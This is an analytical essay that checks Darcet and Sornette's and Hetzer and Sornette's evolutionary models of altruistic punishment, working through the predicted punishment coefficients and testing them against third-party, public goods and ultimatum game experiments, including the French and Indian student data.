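Darcet and Sornette compared this prediction with the third-party experiment described by Fehr and Fischbacher, in which 66 students in Zurich played anonymously and only once, in groups of three. Allocators could transfer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 units. Before learning the actual transfer, each observer stated how much he would spend on punishment for each possible transfer. This gave the experimenters data on transfers that allocators rarely chose, but it may have made observers less angry than a real affront would have. The instructions used the term "deduction points" instead of "punishment." Recipients stated how much punishment they expected.

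When the allocator gave nothing, observers spent 14 units on average, compared with the predicted 16.7. In a straight-line fit to all their decisions, spending rises by 0.28 units for each unit the transfer falls short of 50, and is close to zero at an even split. The table compares this fitted line with the prediction.

| Transfer | Predicted spending | Spending on the fitted line | What the allocator keeps on the fitted line |
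|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 59 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 58 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 56 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 55 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 53 |

Each unit of shortfall widens the payoff gap by two, so a slope of 0.28 means a *k* of 0.14, about a sixth below the predicted value. The prediction certainly has the right shape, and Darcet and Sornette call the agreement good, given that they had no parameter to adjust.

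However, the measured *k* of 0.14 is too low to make a selfish allocator share. At that value, transferring one more unit costs the allocator 1 unit and saves her only 0.84. A selfish allocator who knew how observers behave on average would therefore transfer nothing, and Darcet and Sornette's own analysis implies the same for any *k* below 1/6. Allocators actually transferred 24.5 units on average, only a little more than the 20% or so that people typically give in dictator games, where nobody can punish them. There is therefore little sign that punishment deterred unfairness, even though observers punished by roughly the amount that should deter it.

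The prediction is closer to what recipients expected. They thought observers would spend 0.33 units per unit of shortfall, and so do 9.9 units of damage for every 10 units the allocator withheld, which is almost exactly the full deterrent. With so few participants, the difference between expected and actual punishment was not statistically significant, so chance could also explain why observers fell short of 1/6.

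Individuals differ greatly in how much they punish. According to Fehr and Fischbacher, 55% of observers punished transfers below 50, while 70–80% of recipients expected them to. If observers spent an average of 14 units when the allocator gave nothing, those who did punish must have spent about 25 each, which removes 75 units from the allocator. The measured coefficient of 0.14 is therefore an average of people who spend nothing and people who punish much more harshly than the calculation requires. This variation doesn't matter to an allocator who cares only about her expected earnings, but it does matter if *k* is supposed to describe an inclination that evolution gave to everyone.

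Darcet and Sornette note that the fit improves if people regard a split of 60 to 40 as fair. If punishment then falls to zero at a transfer of 40 and the slope stays the same, observers should spend 13.3 units when the allocator gives nothing, close to the measured 14. But more than half of the observers also punished a transfer of 40, which this assumption treats as fair. Choosing the fair split to fit the data also adds an adjustable parameter, which the calculation was supposed to avoid.

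### The public goods game

The calculation is harder in the public goods game, because each member can both punish and suffer punishment, and nobody knows the others' contributions when deciding on her own. Darcet and Sornette simplify it by dividing a member's earnings into separate dealings with each of the other *n* − 1 members. A unit contributed costs her 1 − *g*/*n* after her own share of the return. Divided among the others, this is

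*a* = (1 − *g*/*n*)/(*n* − 1),

which is 0.6/3 = 0.2 in the four-person game.

Now suppose she considers contributing one unit more. Let *F* be the chance that a given other member contributes no more than she does. In her dealings with him, she loses *a* whatever he does. With probability 1 − *F* he contributes more than she does. Her extra unit then narrows the gap, he spends *k* less on punishing her, and she saves *kr*. With probability *F* he contributes no more than she does. Her extra unit then widens the gap, and she spends *k* more on punishing him. Altogether, her expected earnings change by

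−*a* + *k*[*r*(1 − *F*) − *F*].

The last term is unusual because Darcet and Sornette treat a member's own anger as something she cannot suppress, so a generous contribution commits her to spending more to punish those who give less.

Setting this expression to zero gives a different *k* for each value of *F*. The values below use the payoffs of the four-person game.

| Chance that another member gives no more (*F*) | *k* at which one more unit neither pays nor costs |
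|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 or more | none |

A mild threat is enough to make a member give one more unit if she is sure that everyone else will give more than she does. If she already expects to be among the highest contributors, no threat will work, because she would avoid little punishment by giving more and would have to do a lot of punishing herself. The calculation therefore needs a value for *F*.

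### Why *F* is set to one half

Darcet and Sornette do not know what participants believe about one another. They therefore average the expression over all contributions, weighting each by how common it is. *F* is in effect a member's rank in the population, expressed as a fraction. If 100 people contribute 100 different amounts, the lowest has an *F* of 0.01 and the highest an *F* of 1, and the average is almost exactly one half. This holds whether their contributions are bunched together or far apart, so the unknown distribution drops out of the calculation. With *F* at one half, the condition becomes −*a* + *k*(*r* − 1)/2 = 0, and so

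*k* = 2*a*/(*r* − 1) = 2(1 − *g*/*n*)/[(*n* − 1)(*r* − 1)].

For *n* = 4, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1.6, this gives 0.4/2 = 0.2.

Darcet and Sornette also offer a psychological reason for the average. They say that people enter an unfamiliar game with an expectation formed over the many situations since childhood that called for cooperation, rather than one fitted to the group in front of them.

When *k* is 0.2, most members have a reason to change their contributions, although the average member does not. A member whose *F* is one quarter gains 0.2 units in her dealings with each of the others by contributing one unit more, while a member whose *F* is three quarters loses 0.2. Each member does best to contribute the median of what she expects from the others. This encourages members to contribute similar amounts, but it does not determine whether they all give 5 units or 20.

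If people's contributions do converge, *F* no longer averages one half. Someone who gives the same amount counts as giving no more, so ties raise *F*. When contributions are spread evenly over the 21 whole numbers from 0 to 20, the average is 0.52, which raises *k* only to 0.22. But when everyone contributes the same amount, *F* is 1 for everybody, and no *k* satisfies the condition. Darcet and Sornette describe equal contributions as the ideal outcome, since nobody then has to pay for punishment. The value of 0.2 thus applies to a population still some way from this ideal. Darcet and Sornette acknowledge that they hold the distribution of contributions fixed, although in their simulations it shifts when punishment is very efficient.

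### Predicted and measured spending in groups

Darcet and Sornette tested the result against an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. Participants played six rounds of the four-person game with the option to punish, joining a new group each round. Cooperation flourished with this option and broke down without it.

If the other three members all contributed more than the target, the rule implies that together they spend 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 units for each unit by which the target falls short of their average. If they each give 15 units and the target gives 5, they should therefore spend 6 units on punishment, and the target should lose 18. If only one other member gave more than the target, that member should spend 0.2 units for each unit of difference between their contributions.

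Darcet and Sornette simulated 20,000 games to see how much the prediction should vary by chance. In each game, four players contributed random amounts between 0 and 20 units and punished with a *k* of 0.2. They then sorted the real participants by how far each was above or below the average of the other three, and compared what the group spent on punishing them with the simulated results. They call the agreement "striking", and it extends to the rule's prediction that even people who gave slightly more than average receive some punishment. For example, if the others gave 4, 6 and 17 units, a member who gave 12 is 3 units above their average of 9, but the one who gave 17 still spends 1 unit on punishing her.

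A more direct test compares people in pairs, since *k* is defined for pairs. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, did this with data from both of Fehr and Gächter's experiments, leaving out the last round of each. The amount one member spent on punishing another was roughly proportional to the difference in their contributions, with a slope of about 0.2. This slope is not a pure measure of altruistic punishment, because some groups in the earlier experiment stayed together, so a selfish player could punish for strategic reasons.

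The prediction failed for participants who gave 8 to 14 units more than the average of the others. Someone that far above average can almost never be in a group with someone who gave even more, and the simulated games contained no such case. Real participants still spent money to punish these people. Darcet and Sornette attribute this to low contributors who punished high ones, and Hetzer and Sornette set it aside as anomalous.

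Leaving punishment of higher contributors out of the rule affects the calculation as well as the fit. Suppose that members also spend *h* units on anyone who gave more than they did, for each unit of the difference. A member who raises her contribution then faces more of this punishment from those who gave less. Averaging as before gives the condition *k* − *h* = 2*a*/(*r* − 1), so *k* has to exceed *h* by 0.2. An *h* of 0.03, for example, would raise the predicted *k* to 0.23. Fehr and Gächter's data contain only a small amount of such punishment, which changes the prediction little. But in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared 16 groups of participants around the world and found that some punished high contributors as much as low ones. If *h* equals *k*, no level of punishment satisfies the condition.

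### Deterrence or indifference

Darcet and Sornette attribute both coefficients to the same evolutionary process but choose them by different criteria. They use the cheapest punishment that deters unfairness in the third-party game, and the punishment that leaves the average member indifferent in the public goods game.

Which of these one uses makes a large difference in the public goods game. Suppose that everyone contributes the same amount and one member considers holding back a unit, which would save him 0.6. Each of the other three would spend *k* on punishing him, and together they would take 9*k* from him. Holding back therefore becomes unprofitable once *k* exceeds 0.6/9, or 0.067. This is the minimum needed to deter him, and it is a third of the coefficient that Darcet and Sornette calculated and that participants showed.

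At a *k* of 0.2, a free rider loses three times as much as he gains by not contributing. Suppose three members contribute 20 units each and the fourth contributes nothing. Before punishment, the free rider has 44 units, compared with the 32 he would have had if he had contributed. Each contributor then spends 4 units on punishing him. He loses 36 units and ends with 8, while the contributors end with 20 each. In the third-party game, by contrast, the allocator is supposed to lose exactly what she gained.

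Other conditions would give still other coefficients, all without adjustable parameters.

| Condition in the four-person game | *k* |
|---|---|
| Holding back does not pay if all three others punish | 0.067 |
| Three equal contributors bring a lower contributor down to their own payoff | 0.125 |
| The average member is indifferent, ignoring what she spends on punishing | 0.133 |
| The average member is indifferent, including what she spends on punishing | 0.20 |
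| Holding back does not pay if only one other member punishes | 0.20 |

The value in the last row comes from a much simpler idea, that each punisher alone does enough damage to cancel the target's gain. The target gains 1 − *g*/*n* for each unit he holds back, so a punisher has to spend (1 − *g*/*n*)/*r*, which is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The third-party game has only one possible punisher, and the same idea gives 1/(2*r*). This idea therefore gives both of Darcet and Sornette's values without any assumption about *F*.

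The two formulas for the public goods game agree only because of the payoffs Fehr and Gächter happened to choose. In a group of eight with the same multiplier of 1.6 and efficiency, the average member is indifferent at a *k* of 0.11, whereas a lone punisher needs 0.27 to deter. A match at 0.2 in groups of four is therefore evidence for the number, but it cannot show that Darcet and Sornette derived it correctly. The experiment was also several years old when they published their calculation, so they were explaining a known result rather than predicting it.

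Darcet and Sornette's two calculations could be made consistent by using average indifference as the condition in both games. In the third-party game, the allocator's gain from transferring one more unit is the same at every transfer below 50, so averaging over these transfers also gives 1/(2*r*). But this condition needs its own justification. Darcet and Sornette argue that chance dominates adaptation, so that *k* can respond reliably only to the average situation. If *k* were above 0.2, the average member would gain by contributing more, and if it were below 0.2, by contributing less. Contributions therefore have no tendency to drift when *k* is 0.2. This explains why contributions might stay where they are for a given *k*, but not why *k* itself should stay at 0.2.

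### The missing benefit to the punisher

In the third-party game, Darcet and Sornette optimise the allocator's earnings. Their calculation leaves out the observer's 50 units and all four possible sources of gain for a punisher. The observer would maximise his own earnings with a *k* of zero.

Darcet and Sornette use the observer's costs to choose among the coefficients that deter. Once deterrence works, allocators give 50 and the observer pays nothing, whether his *k* is 1/6 or 1. But if an allocator occasionally gives less, a high *k* costs the observer more than a low one, so they expect the lowest *k* that deters. By the same reasoning, a *k* of 0.1 would cost him less than 1/6, and zero would cost him least. Allocators who cannot tell observers apart respond to how they punish on average, so a single observer who punishes less than the rest saves money and is still treated as fairly as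 everyone else if he becomes a recipient. Selection among individuals would therefore push *k* below 1/6, even though 1/6 is the best value for the population as a whole.

The equation for the public goods game does include the cost of punishing, but again no benefit from it. It also uses a single *k* for two different things, the inclination of others to punish a member and her own inclination to punish them. If we separate them, the change in her earnings from contributing one more unit is

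−*a* + *k*(others) × *r*(1 − *F*) − *k*(own) × *F*.

With both coefficients at 0.2 and *F* at one half, this is zero. For a member who never punishes, the last term disappears and the result is +0.1. This second-order free rider has more reason to contribute than the punishers, and she earns at least as much as they do at any given contribution. Darcet and Sornette say that their approach "bypasses by construction" the second-order free-rider problem, because they assume that everyone has the same *k*, so nobody can free-ride on other people's punishment. In a later version, Hetzer and Sornette replace a member's own earnings with her earnings relative to the rest of the group. This raises the calculated coefficient to 0.25, but they still treat *k* as a norm that everyone shares.

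### The as-if reply

Darcet and Sornette attribute preferences to the "collective global organization" of groups and not to each individual's optimisation, so they would reject the idea that an observer should choose his own *k*. Allocators and observers know the punishment rule, consciously or by instinct, because they share an evolutionary history. An observer can put himself in the allocator's place and sense how much punishment would make her unfairness pointless.

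They add that punishment, on this view, is not an attempt to restore fairness. In their third-party prediction, for example, if the allocator gives nothing and the observer spends 16.7 units on punishment, the allocator ends with 50 units, the observer with 33.3, and the recipient with nothing. The punishment removes the allocator's profit from unfairness without helping the recipient.

This is a good answer to the objection that nobody performs such calculations, but not to the objection about free-riding, because selection among individuals need not produce what is best for the group. Darcet and Sornette leave open whether selection acted on individuals or on groups, and say that their formulas could apply to either. Competition between groups would be the more natural basis for the third-party result, since deterring effectively with the fewest resources leaves more for the whole group.

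Darcet and Sornette also support the as-if claim with a simulation in which the agents have no foresight. The agents begin with random contributions and random values of *k*, and those that run out of resources die and are replaced. The simulation covers only the public goods game, so it cannot confirm the value of 1/(2*r*) for third parties, which rests on the reasoning above and on data from 22 observers. The agents also adapt to a single game played repeatedly. Darcet and Sornette acknowledge that people, by contrast, apply inclinations formed elsewhere to new games, an ability the agents did not develop.

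## What rejection rates does the calculation predict in the ultimatum game?

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or reject, so he cannot choose how much to spend on punishment. In *Emergence of Human Cooperation and Altruism by Evolutionary Feedback Selection*, an earlier version of their paper, Darcet and Sornette still assume that punishment rises linearly with the gap between the two shares, so they have to convert the amount spent into a probability of rejection.

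### From spending to rejection

For an offer of *m* out of 100 units, the gap between the shares is 100 − 2*m*, so the linear rule calls for spending of *k*(100 − 2*m*). Suppose that *k* is 0.2 and the offer is 20. The gap is 60, and the rule calls for 12 units. Rejecting costs the responder 20, so he spends 12 on average if he rejects such offers 60% of the time. In general, the rejection rate is

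*k*(100 − 2*m*)/*m*.

At a rejection rate of 60%, a proposer who offers 20 units loses 48 on average (60% of 80). This is 4 times the 12 units the responder spends on average, consistent with an efficiency of 4. The proposer's average loss is the same whether every responder rejects 60% of such offers or 60% of responders reject all of them.

A higher offer lowers the rejection rate in two ways, because it narrows the gap and makes rejecting more expensive. The proposer can expect to earn

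100 − *m* − *k*(100 − *m*)(100 − 2*m*)/*m*.

If she raises her offer slightly, her expected earnings change, per unit, by

−1 + *k*(10,000/*m*² − 2).

The −1 is the unit the proposer gives away, and the rest is what she saves because responders reject less often. In the third-party game, this saving was the same at every transfer, so a single *k* made it equal to the cost. In the ultimatum game, the saving is largest at low offers, where the rejection rate changes steeply and the proposer has most to lose. Each offer therefore has its own *k* at which raising the offer slightly leaves her expected payoff unchanged.

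| Offer | Efficiency of rejecting | *k* at which a slightly higher offer neither pays nor costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.01 |

To get a single value, Darcet and Sornette average over the offers that proposers actually make.

### Two ways to average

Suppose that half of all proposers offer 50, 30% offer 40 and 20% offer 30. The formula that Darcet and Sornette use is

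*k* = E[1/(10,000/*m*² − 2)],

where E stands for the average over all offers. It takes the values of *k* in the table and weights each by how common the offer is. Here this gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.34. Responders should then reject 17% of offers of 40 and 46% of offers of 30. For an offer of 20, however, the predicted rejection rate is 103%, and for an offer of 10 it is 274%. The formula therefore needs a cap at 100%, which it reaches in this example at an offer of about 20. Below that point, the equation for the proposer's earnings fails too. It implies that she gains by raising her offer from 5 to 6, when in fact responders would reject both.

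The formula also differs from the procedure that Darcet and Sornette describe. They say that they average the change in the proposer's expected earnings over all offers and set the result to zero. That condition is −1 + *k* × E[10,000/*m*² − 2] = 0, which gives

*k* = 1/E[10,000/*m*² − 2].

In the example, the average in the denominator is 4.1, so *k* is about 0.24 instead of 0.34. Predicted rejection falls from 46% to 33% at an offer of 30, and from 17% to 12% at an offer of 40. Darcet and Sornette do not give this second formula, but it follows from their description and matches their method in the public goods game, where they average the change in earnings. They could not have averaged separate values of *k* there, because no *k* works for a member who expects to give more than most others. The formula they use for the ultimatum game gives a higher *k* than the second formula unless every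 proposer makes the same offer, in which case the two agree.

The difference matters because very low offers hardly affect the *k* from Darcet and Sornette's formula but can greatly reduce the alternative. If one proposer in twenty offered 10 instead of 50, the formula's *k* would fall only from 0.34 to 0.32, while the alternative would fall from 0.24 to 0.11. A single offer of zero would reduce the alternative to zero.

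Their formula has the opposite weakness of being very sensitive to generous offers. For an offer of 70, 1/(10,000/*m*² − 2) is 24.5, so one such offer among a hundred would add almost 0.25 to *k*. The equation does not apply to offers above an even split, because the linear rule sets punishment to zero there, so one has to leave them out or count them as 50.

### Why almost any level is consistent

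To see what selection contributes to the result, one can turn the calculation round and ask which offer is best for a proposer who faces a given *k*. Her expected earnings are highest when the change in them is zero, which happens at an offer of

100/√(2 + 1/*k*).

If *k* is 0.1, the proposer's best offer is 29, and responders reject about 15% of such offers. Her best offer rises to 38 if *k* is 0.2, 43 if *k* is 0.3, and 50 if *k* is 0.5. She has no reason to offer more than 50, because responders never reject an even split.

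Now suppose that all proposers make the offer that earns them the most. With a *k* of 0.1, they all offer 29, and applying the formula to these offers gives 0.1 again. With a *k* of 0.3, they all offer 43, and the formula gives 0.3. The same holds for every *k* up to one half, so selection for proposers who earn as much as possible could adapt offers to any of these levels of punishment but could not determine the level. Here the level comes from the offers that the experimenters observed, whereas in the third-party game the rules alone gave a *k* of 1/(2*r*).

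Darcet and Sornette emphasise that they have no adjustable parameter, which is true in that they do not tune *k* to the rejection rates. But the offers come from the same experiment as the rejections, and proposers consider what responders will accept when choosing their offers. A match between offers and rejections may only mean that proposers anticipate responders' behaviour well. That behaviour could have a quite different cause, such as a dislike of unequal shares unrelated to deterrence.

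Darcet and Sornette treat the dependence on offers as part of their theory. They suggest that *k* evolved together with local norms about how much people should offer, so groups with low offers should also have low rejection rates. Almost any theory would predict this, however, since proposers can offer less when responders are lenient.

### The least rejection that makes fairness pay

In the third-party game, Darcet and Sornette looked for the cheapest punishment that makes an even split worthwhile. One can do the same here without assuming a straight line. A proposer who offers 50 keeps 50 for certain. If she offers less, she keeps 100 − *m* whenever the responder accepts. For this to be worth no more than 50 on average, he must reject at a rate of at least

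(50 − *m*)/(100 − *m*).

The predicted rejection rate is 17% at an offer of 40, 29% at 30 and 38% at 20. It never exceeds 50%, even at an offer of zero, because a proposer who tries to keep everything can get at most twice what she would keep from an even split.

The corresponding spending rises and then falls as offers shrink. It averages 6.7 units at an offer of 40, 8.6 at 30 and only 4.4 at 10, since a responder who rejects a tiny offer gives up very little. The linear rule requires spending to keep rising as offers fall, even though each rejection costs less, which is why its rejection rates go above 100%. For an even split to be the best offer under the linear rule, *k* must be at least one half, and at that value responders would have to reject two thirds of offers of 30 and every offer of 25 or less. The linear assumption did no harm in the third-party game, where the cheapest deterrent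 happened to be linear, but here it makes deterrence more expensive than necessary.

In *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki entry on decision theory, Yudkowsky arrives at nearly the same minimum by asking how a rational responder should behave if proposers can predict his policy. Accepting every offer would invite low ones, but rejecting everything below an even split would leave both players with nothing whenever they honestly disagreed, even slightly, about what is fair. Yudkowsky therefore suggests rejecting unfair offers just often enough that they earn the proposer slightly less than a fair one would. If offered 4 dollars out of 10, the responder would accept about 83% of the time, so the proposer could expect just under 5 dollars and the responder 3.32.

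People reject more often than that. The table compares the predictions with actual rejection rates, calculated from acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an earlier study. The two columns for *k* use the invented offers from the example, so they illustrate the prediction but do not test it.

| Offer | *k* = 0.34 | *k* = 0.24 | Least rejection that deters | Rejection rates quoted by Yudkowsky |
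|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| 30 | 46% | 33% | 29% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% (capped) | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% (capped) | 100% (capped) | 44% | 80% |

A *k* of about 0.41 would fit the observed rejection rates for offers of 40 and 30 almost exactly. At that value, responders should reject every offer of 20 or less, but 27% of them accepted an offer of 20 and 20% accepted an offer of 10. The linear rule thus predicts that rejection rises too steeply as offers get low, even with a cap. The minimum rejection rate needed to deter low offers rises too slowly. At the observed rejection rates, a proposer who offered 20 could expect only about 22 units, far less than the 48 she could expect from an even split.

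Yudkowsky suggests that such harshness may make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept 70% of offers of 3 dollars out of 10, which gives the proposer an average of 4.90 dollars, and the others accept 90%, which gives her 6.30 dollars. If more than one responder in fourteen is lenient, she earns more on average by offering 3 dollars than 5. The other responders would then have to reject more often to deter low offers. This could explain why some people reject at more than the minimum rate, but it would make the lenient responders second-order free riders.

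Responders also consider what else the proposer could have done. According to Yudkowsky, they are far more likely to accept 2 dollars out of 10 if they know the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. With a fixed *k*, the linear rule predicts no difference, since the split is the same. If *k* adjusts to the offers people make, and everyone offers the maximum of 20, the formula gives a *k* of 0.04 and a rejection rate of 13%, which is a change in the right direction. But it would give the same 13% if proposers were free to offer more and all chose 20, so it misses the distinction responders seem to care about.

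### French and Indian students

Darcet and Sornette tested the formula on an experiment reported in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility in bargaining* (Boarini, Laslier and Robin, 2009). In 2002 and 2003, students in Grenoble and Delhi played ultimatum games over 10 US dollars, with offers in steps of 50 cents. Each student played six rounds in the same role, with a new partner each time. The experimenters then paid out the earnings from two randomly drawn rounds in local currency, plus 2 dollars for taking part.

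In some sessions, students played against others from their own country. In other sessions, French students made offers to Indian students or the reverse, and the experimenters relayed the decisions through an internet chat. For these cross-country games, participants received information about income per head in both countries and the prices of things students buy, such as coffee and cinema tickets. A dollar bought four or five times as much in India as in France.

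Boarini and colleagues studied what people treat as an equal share when money is worth more to one player than to the other. A fair proposer might split the dollars equally, give more to the poorer player, or equalise what the two could buy with their winnings. The last would favour the French, who need more dollars to buy the same goods. The results pointed in that direction, with Indian proposers offering French responders 3.92 dollars on average and French proposers offering Indian responders only 2.63.

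The table gives the results out of 100 units. The last column shows how often Darcet and Sornette's formula predicts responders will reject an offer of 20. These predictions are rough estimates from the mean and spread of the offers, so only large differences between them matter.

| Proposers and responders | Number of offers | Mean offer | Share of all offers rejected | Share of offers below 30 rejected | Predicted rejection at 20 |
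|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to French | 120 | 34.8 | 22.5% | 60% | about 60% |
| Indian to Indian | 180 | 35.3 | 9.4% | 25% | about 75% |
| Indian to French | 180 | 39.2 | 20.0% | 55% | about 85% |
| French to Indian | 180 | 26.3 | 12.2% | 19% | about 30% |

Darcet and Sornette, who used the full distribution of offers, find that the formula predicts French rejections well. The rough estimate agrees, since *k* is about 0.21 and the observed rejection rate of 60% for offers below 30 is what one would expect if most of these offers were close to 20. However, the sample is small. The 20 French responders made six decisions each and rejected only 27 offers in total, so the rate at any particular offer depends on a few decisions.

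The match also depends on the choice of average. Setting the average change in earnings to zero gives a *k* of about 0.1 for the French games. Responders should then reject only about 30% of offers of 20, half the rate among French students. For the Indian games, where more proposers made very low offers, *k* is lower still, which brings the predicted rejection rates much closer to how Indian students behaved. With this average, the calculation would therefore roughly match the Indian results instead of the French ones.

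The formula that Darcet and Sornette chose clearly fails for the Indian games. They cite the difference between French and Indian participants as evidence that rejection varies with local custom, as their theory implies. But when students played against their compatriots, average offers in the two countries were almost the same. Indian offers varied more, which raises the estimated *k* to about 0.25, so the formula predicts slightly more rejection in India than in France. Indian students rejected low offers less than half as often as French students. In the games between countries, the formula correctly predicts that French responders, who received higher offers, would reject more of the low ones, but it overstates how often either group rejected.

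The explanation that Boarini and colleagues favour does not remove this discrepancy either. They argue that players compare what their winnings will buy, and that one need not assume different cultural norms in France and India. This could explain why offers depended on who was playing whom. But when both players live in the same country, a dollar buys the same for each, so the model predicts the same outcome in Delhi as in Grenoble. In the paper's statistical analysis, however, Indian responders were significantly more willing than French ones to accept a given offer from a compatriot. Boarini and colleagues concede that a cultural difference is harder to rule out for rejections than for offers.

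### Could the exception have been predicted?

Darcet and Sornette explain the failure by concluding that the Indian participants were still learning, so the formula, which assumes a stable state, does not apply. Offers between Indian students fell from nearly 40 to 30 over the six rounds, while French offers stayed roughly constant. Darcet and Sornette also suggest that poverty may have played a part, since people who can barely survive cannot afford to turn down money.

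Differences in purchasing power are a more plausible explanation than poverty, since the participants were university students. An Indian student who rejected 2 dollars gave up as much purchasing power as a French student who rejected 8 or more, and people may be less willing to punish when it costs them more in real terms. One could have predicted this before the experiment, but not from the formula. Higher real stakes increase both players' losses in the same proportion, so the efficiency of rejecting, and therefore the predicted rejection rate, stays the same.

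The theory gives little reason to require that offers be stable, although this requirement could also have been set in advance, since one can check offers without looking at rejections. If *k* reflects inclinations that people acquired over generations or since childhood, responders should already have those inclinations in the first round. Darcet and Sornette also count the third-party experiment as a success, although its participants played only once, so nobody could have checked whether their behaviour was stable.

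The larger problem is that offers should fall when responders reject too rarely for the formula to hold. In the equation for the proposer's earnings, she gains by offering less whenever *k* is below the value that matches her present offer. Excluding cases with falling offers therefore largely excludes the cases in which the prediction fails because responders are too lenient.

Boarini and colleagues recorded how proposers changed their offers after each response. When Indian proposers playing against compatriots had an offer accepted, 43% of them offered less in the next round and 14% offered more. After a rejection, 10 of 13 offered more and none offered less. French proposers reacted similarly: 31% lowered their offers after an acceptance, and 17 of 25 raised them after a rejection. But French proposers were rejected far more often, which kept their offers up.

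The minimum rejection rate that deters low offers gives a simpler account of the same pattern. For offers of 25 or less, responders must reject at least 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the offer, to make an even split more profitable. Indian students rejected only 25% of these offers on average, so low offers were more profitable and proposers moved towards them. French students rejected 60%, which made low offers less profitable than an even split. One could measure rejection rates in other groups and use them to predict which way offers will move. This would predict how proposers learn, but it wouldn't explain why responders in the two cities differed.

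Proposers' learning could explain even the formula's good fit for France. If French responders reject 60% of offers of 20, *k* is 0.2 and a proposer's best offer is 38. In the last round, French proposers offered 37 on average, and their offers had moved closer together. The formula would fit if proposers had simply learned what responders would accept.

The same thing may have been happening in Delhi. Darcet and Sornette describe cooperation there as rapidly vanishing, but proposers were still offering an average of 30 in the sixth round. If most of the low offers were around 20, a rejection rate of 25% corresponds to a *k* of about 0.08, and the best offer for a proposer is then about 27. If the game had continued and offers had settled at about 27, the formula would have given the same *k* and matched the Indian data too, without any change in the responders' behaviour.

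## Why does a later version give 0.25 instead of 0.20?

In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette recalculated the coefficient for the public goods game. They replaced a member's own earnings, which Darcet and Sornette had used, with her relative payoff, which is her earnings minus the other members' average earnings. This change raises the predicted *k* from 0.20 to 0.25.

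### Comparing oneself with the group

Suppose a member considers contributing one more unit without knowing what the others will give. Let *A* be the share of the other members she expects to give more than she does. The table shows the effect of the extra unit in the four-person game, with a multiplier of 1.6 and an efficiency of 3.

| Effect of one more unit | Her own payoff | Average payoff of the others | Difference |
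|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution and return | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1 |
| Less punishment from those who give more | +9*kA* | +*kA* | +8*kA* |
| More punishment of those who give less | −3*k*(1 − *A*) | −3*k*(1 − *A*) | 0 |

In the second row, each member who gives more than she does spends *k* less on punishing her, which saves her 3*k*. In the third row, she spends *k* more on punishing each member who gives less than she does, and each of them loses 3*k* more. Because there are three other members and the efficiency is 3, her added cost equals the fall in the three others' average payoff, so the two cancel.

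Her relative payoff therefore changes by −1 + 8*kA*, which is zero when *k* is 1/(8*A*). If she expects half of the others to give more, *k* is 0.25. For any group size and efficiency, the same steps give

*k* = 1/[1 − *n* + *r* + *A*(*n* − 2)(1 + *r*)],

and with *A* at one half this simplifies to

*k* = 2/[*n*(*r* − 1)].

The multiplier *g* has dropped out because each unit she contributes returns the same 0.4 to her and to every other member. Contributing changes her position relative to them only by the unit she gives up. A larger multiplier would raise everyone's payoff equally.

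The absolute-payoff version counts the return she gets from an extra unit, so the unit costs her only 0.6. With *A* at one half, the two punishment rows add 3*k* to her payoff, which balances that cost when *k* = 0.6/3 = 0.20. In relative terms, the unit costs 1 and the punishment rows add 4*k*, so they balance at *k* = 1/4 = 0.25. The relative value is (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *g*) times the absolute one, or 1.25 times in this game.

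The published derivation contains a mistake at this point. Hetzer and Sornette state that their equation 17 follows from equation 15, and that solving it for *k* gives equation 18. But the printed equation 17 is

−1 + *g*/*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*Ar* + *A* − 1) = 0,

which is the condition for absolute payoffs. It still contains *g*, and with *A* at one half it gives 0.20. Equation 18, the general formula for *k* above, is correct but follows from equation 15. The value of 0.25 therefore survives the mistake.

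### The threshold at one eighth

Now suppose that one member of a group of equal contributors gives a unit less. As before, he saves 0.6 and loses 9*k* to punishment. But each of the others also loses 0.4 and spends *k*, so his relative payoff changes by 1 − 8*k*, which is zero when *k* is 1/8. In general the threshold is

*k* = 1/(*nr* − *r* − 1).

This is the formula for *k* with *A* set to 1, since everyone else now gives more than he does.

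When *k* is below 1/8, a member always gets ahead by giving less than the others, and contributions fall to the minimum that agents in the model need to survive. When *k* is above 1/8, a member of an otherwise equal group falls behind by giving less, and also falls behind by giving more, losing 1 unit relative to the others for each extra unit given, whatever *k* is. Matching the others is then best, and the group can settle at 5 units each as easily as at 20. In a pair with an efficiency of 3, however, giving more puts a member ahead once *k* exceeds one half, because punishing the less generous partner takes more from him than from the punisher. Hetzer and Sornette's claim that giving more than the others is never an advantage in any such game is therefore too general.

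A member who holds back can lose money and still end up better off relative to the others. If *k* is 0.1 and he holds back 10 units while the others contribute equally, he saves 6 units and loses 9 to punishment, which leaves him 3 units poorer. Each of the others loses 4 units of return and spends 1 on punishing him, and so is 5 units poorer. He therefore gains 2 units relative to each of them. This happens whenever *k* lies between 1/15, above which holding back lowers his absolute payoff, and 1/8, above which it also lowers his relative payoff.

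Hetzer and Sornette use this gap to argue that selfish agents cannot sustain cooperation. They only want to avoid earning less than before, so they settle for a *k* between 1/15 and 1/8, and lower contributions spread. Agents with *disadvantageous inequity aversion* dislike doing worse than others who contributed the same or less. To avoid this, they need a *k* above 1/8, which makes it worthwhile to match others' contributions.

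### Where the value of one half comes from

Disadvantageous inequity aversion gives only a minimum for *k*. To derive 0.25, Hetzer and Sornette argue that above the threshold each member does best to contribute the median of what she expects from the others. Half of the others then contribute more than she does, so *A* is one half.

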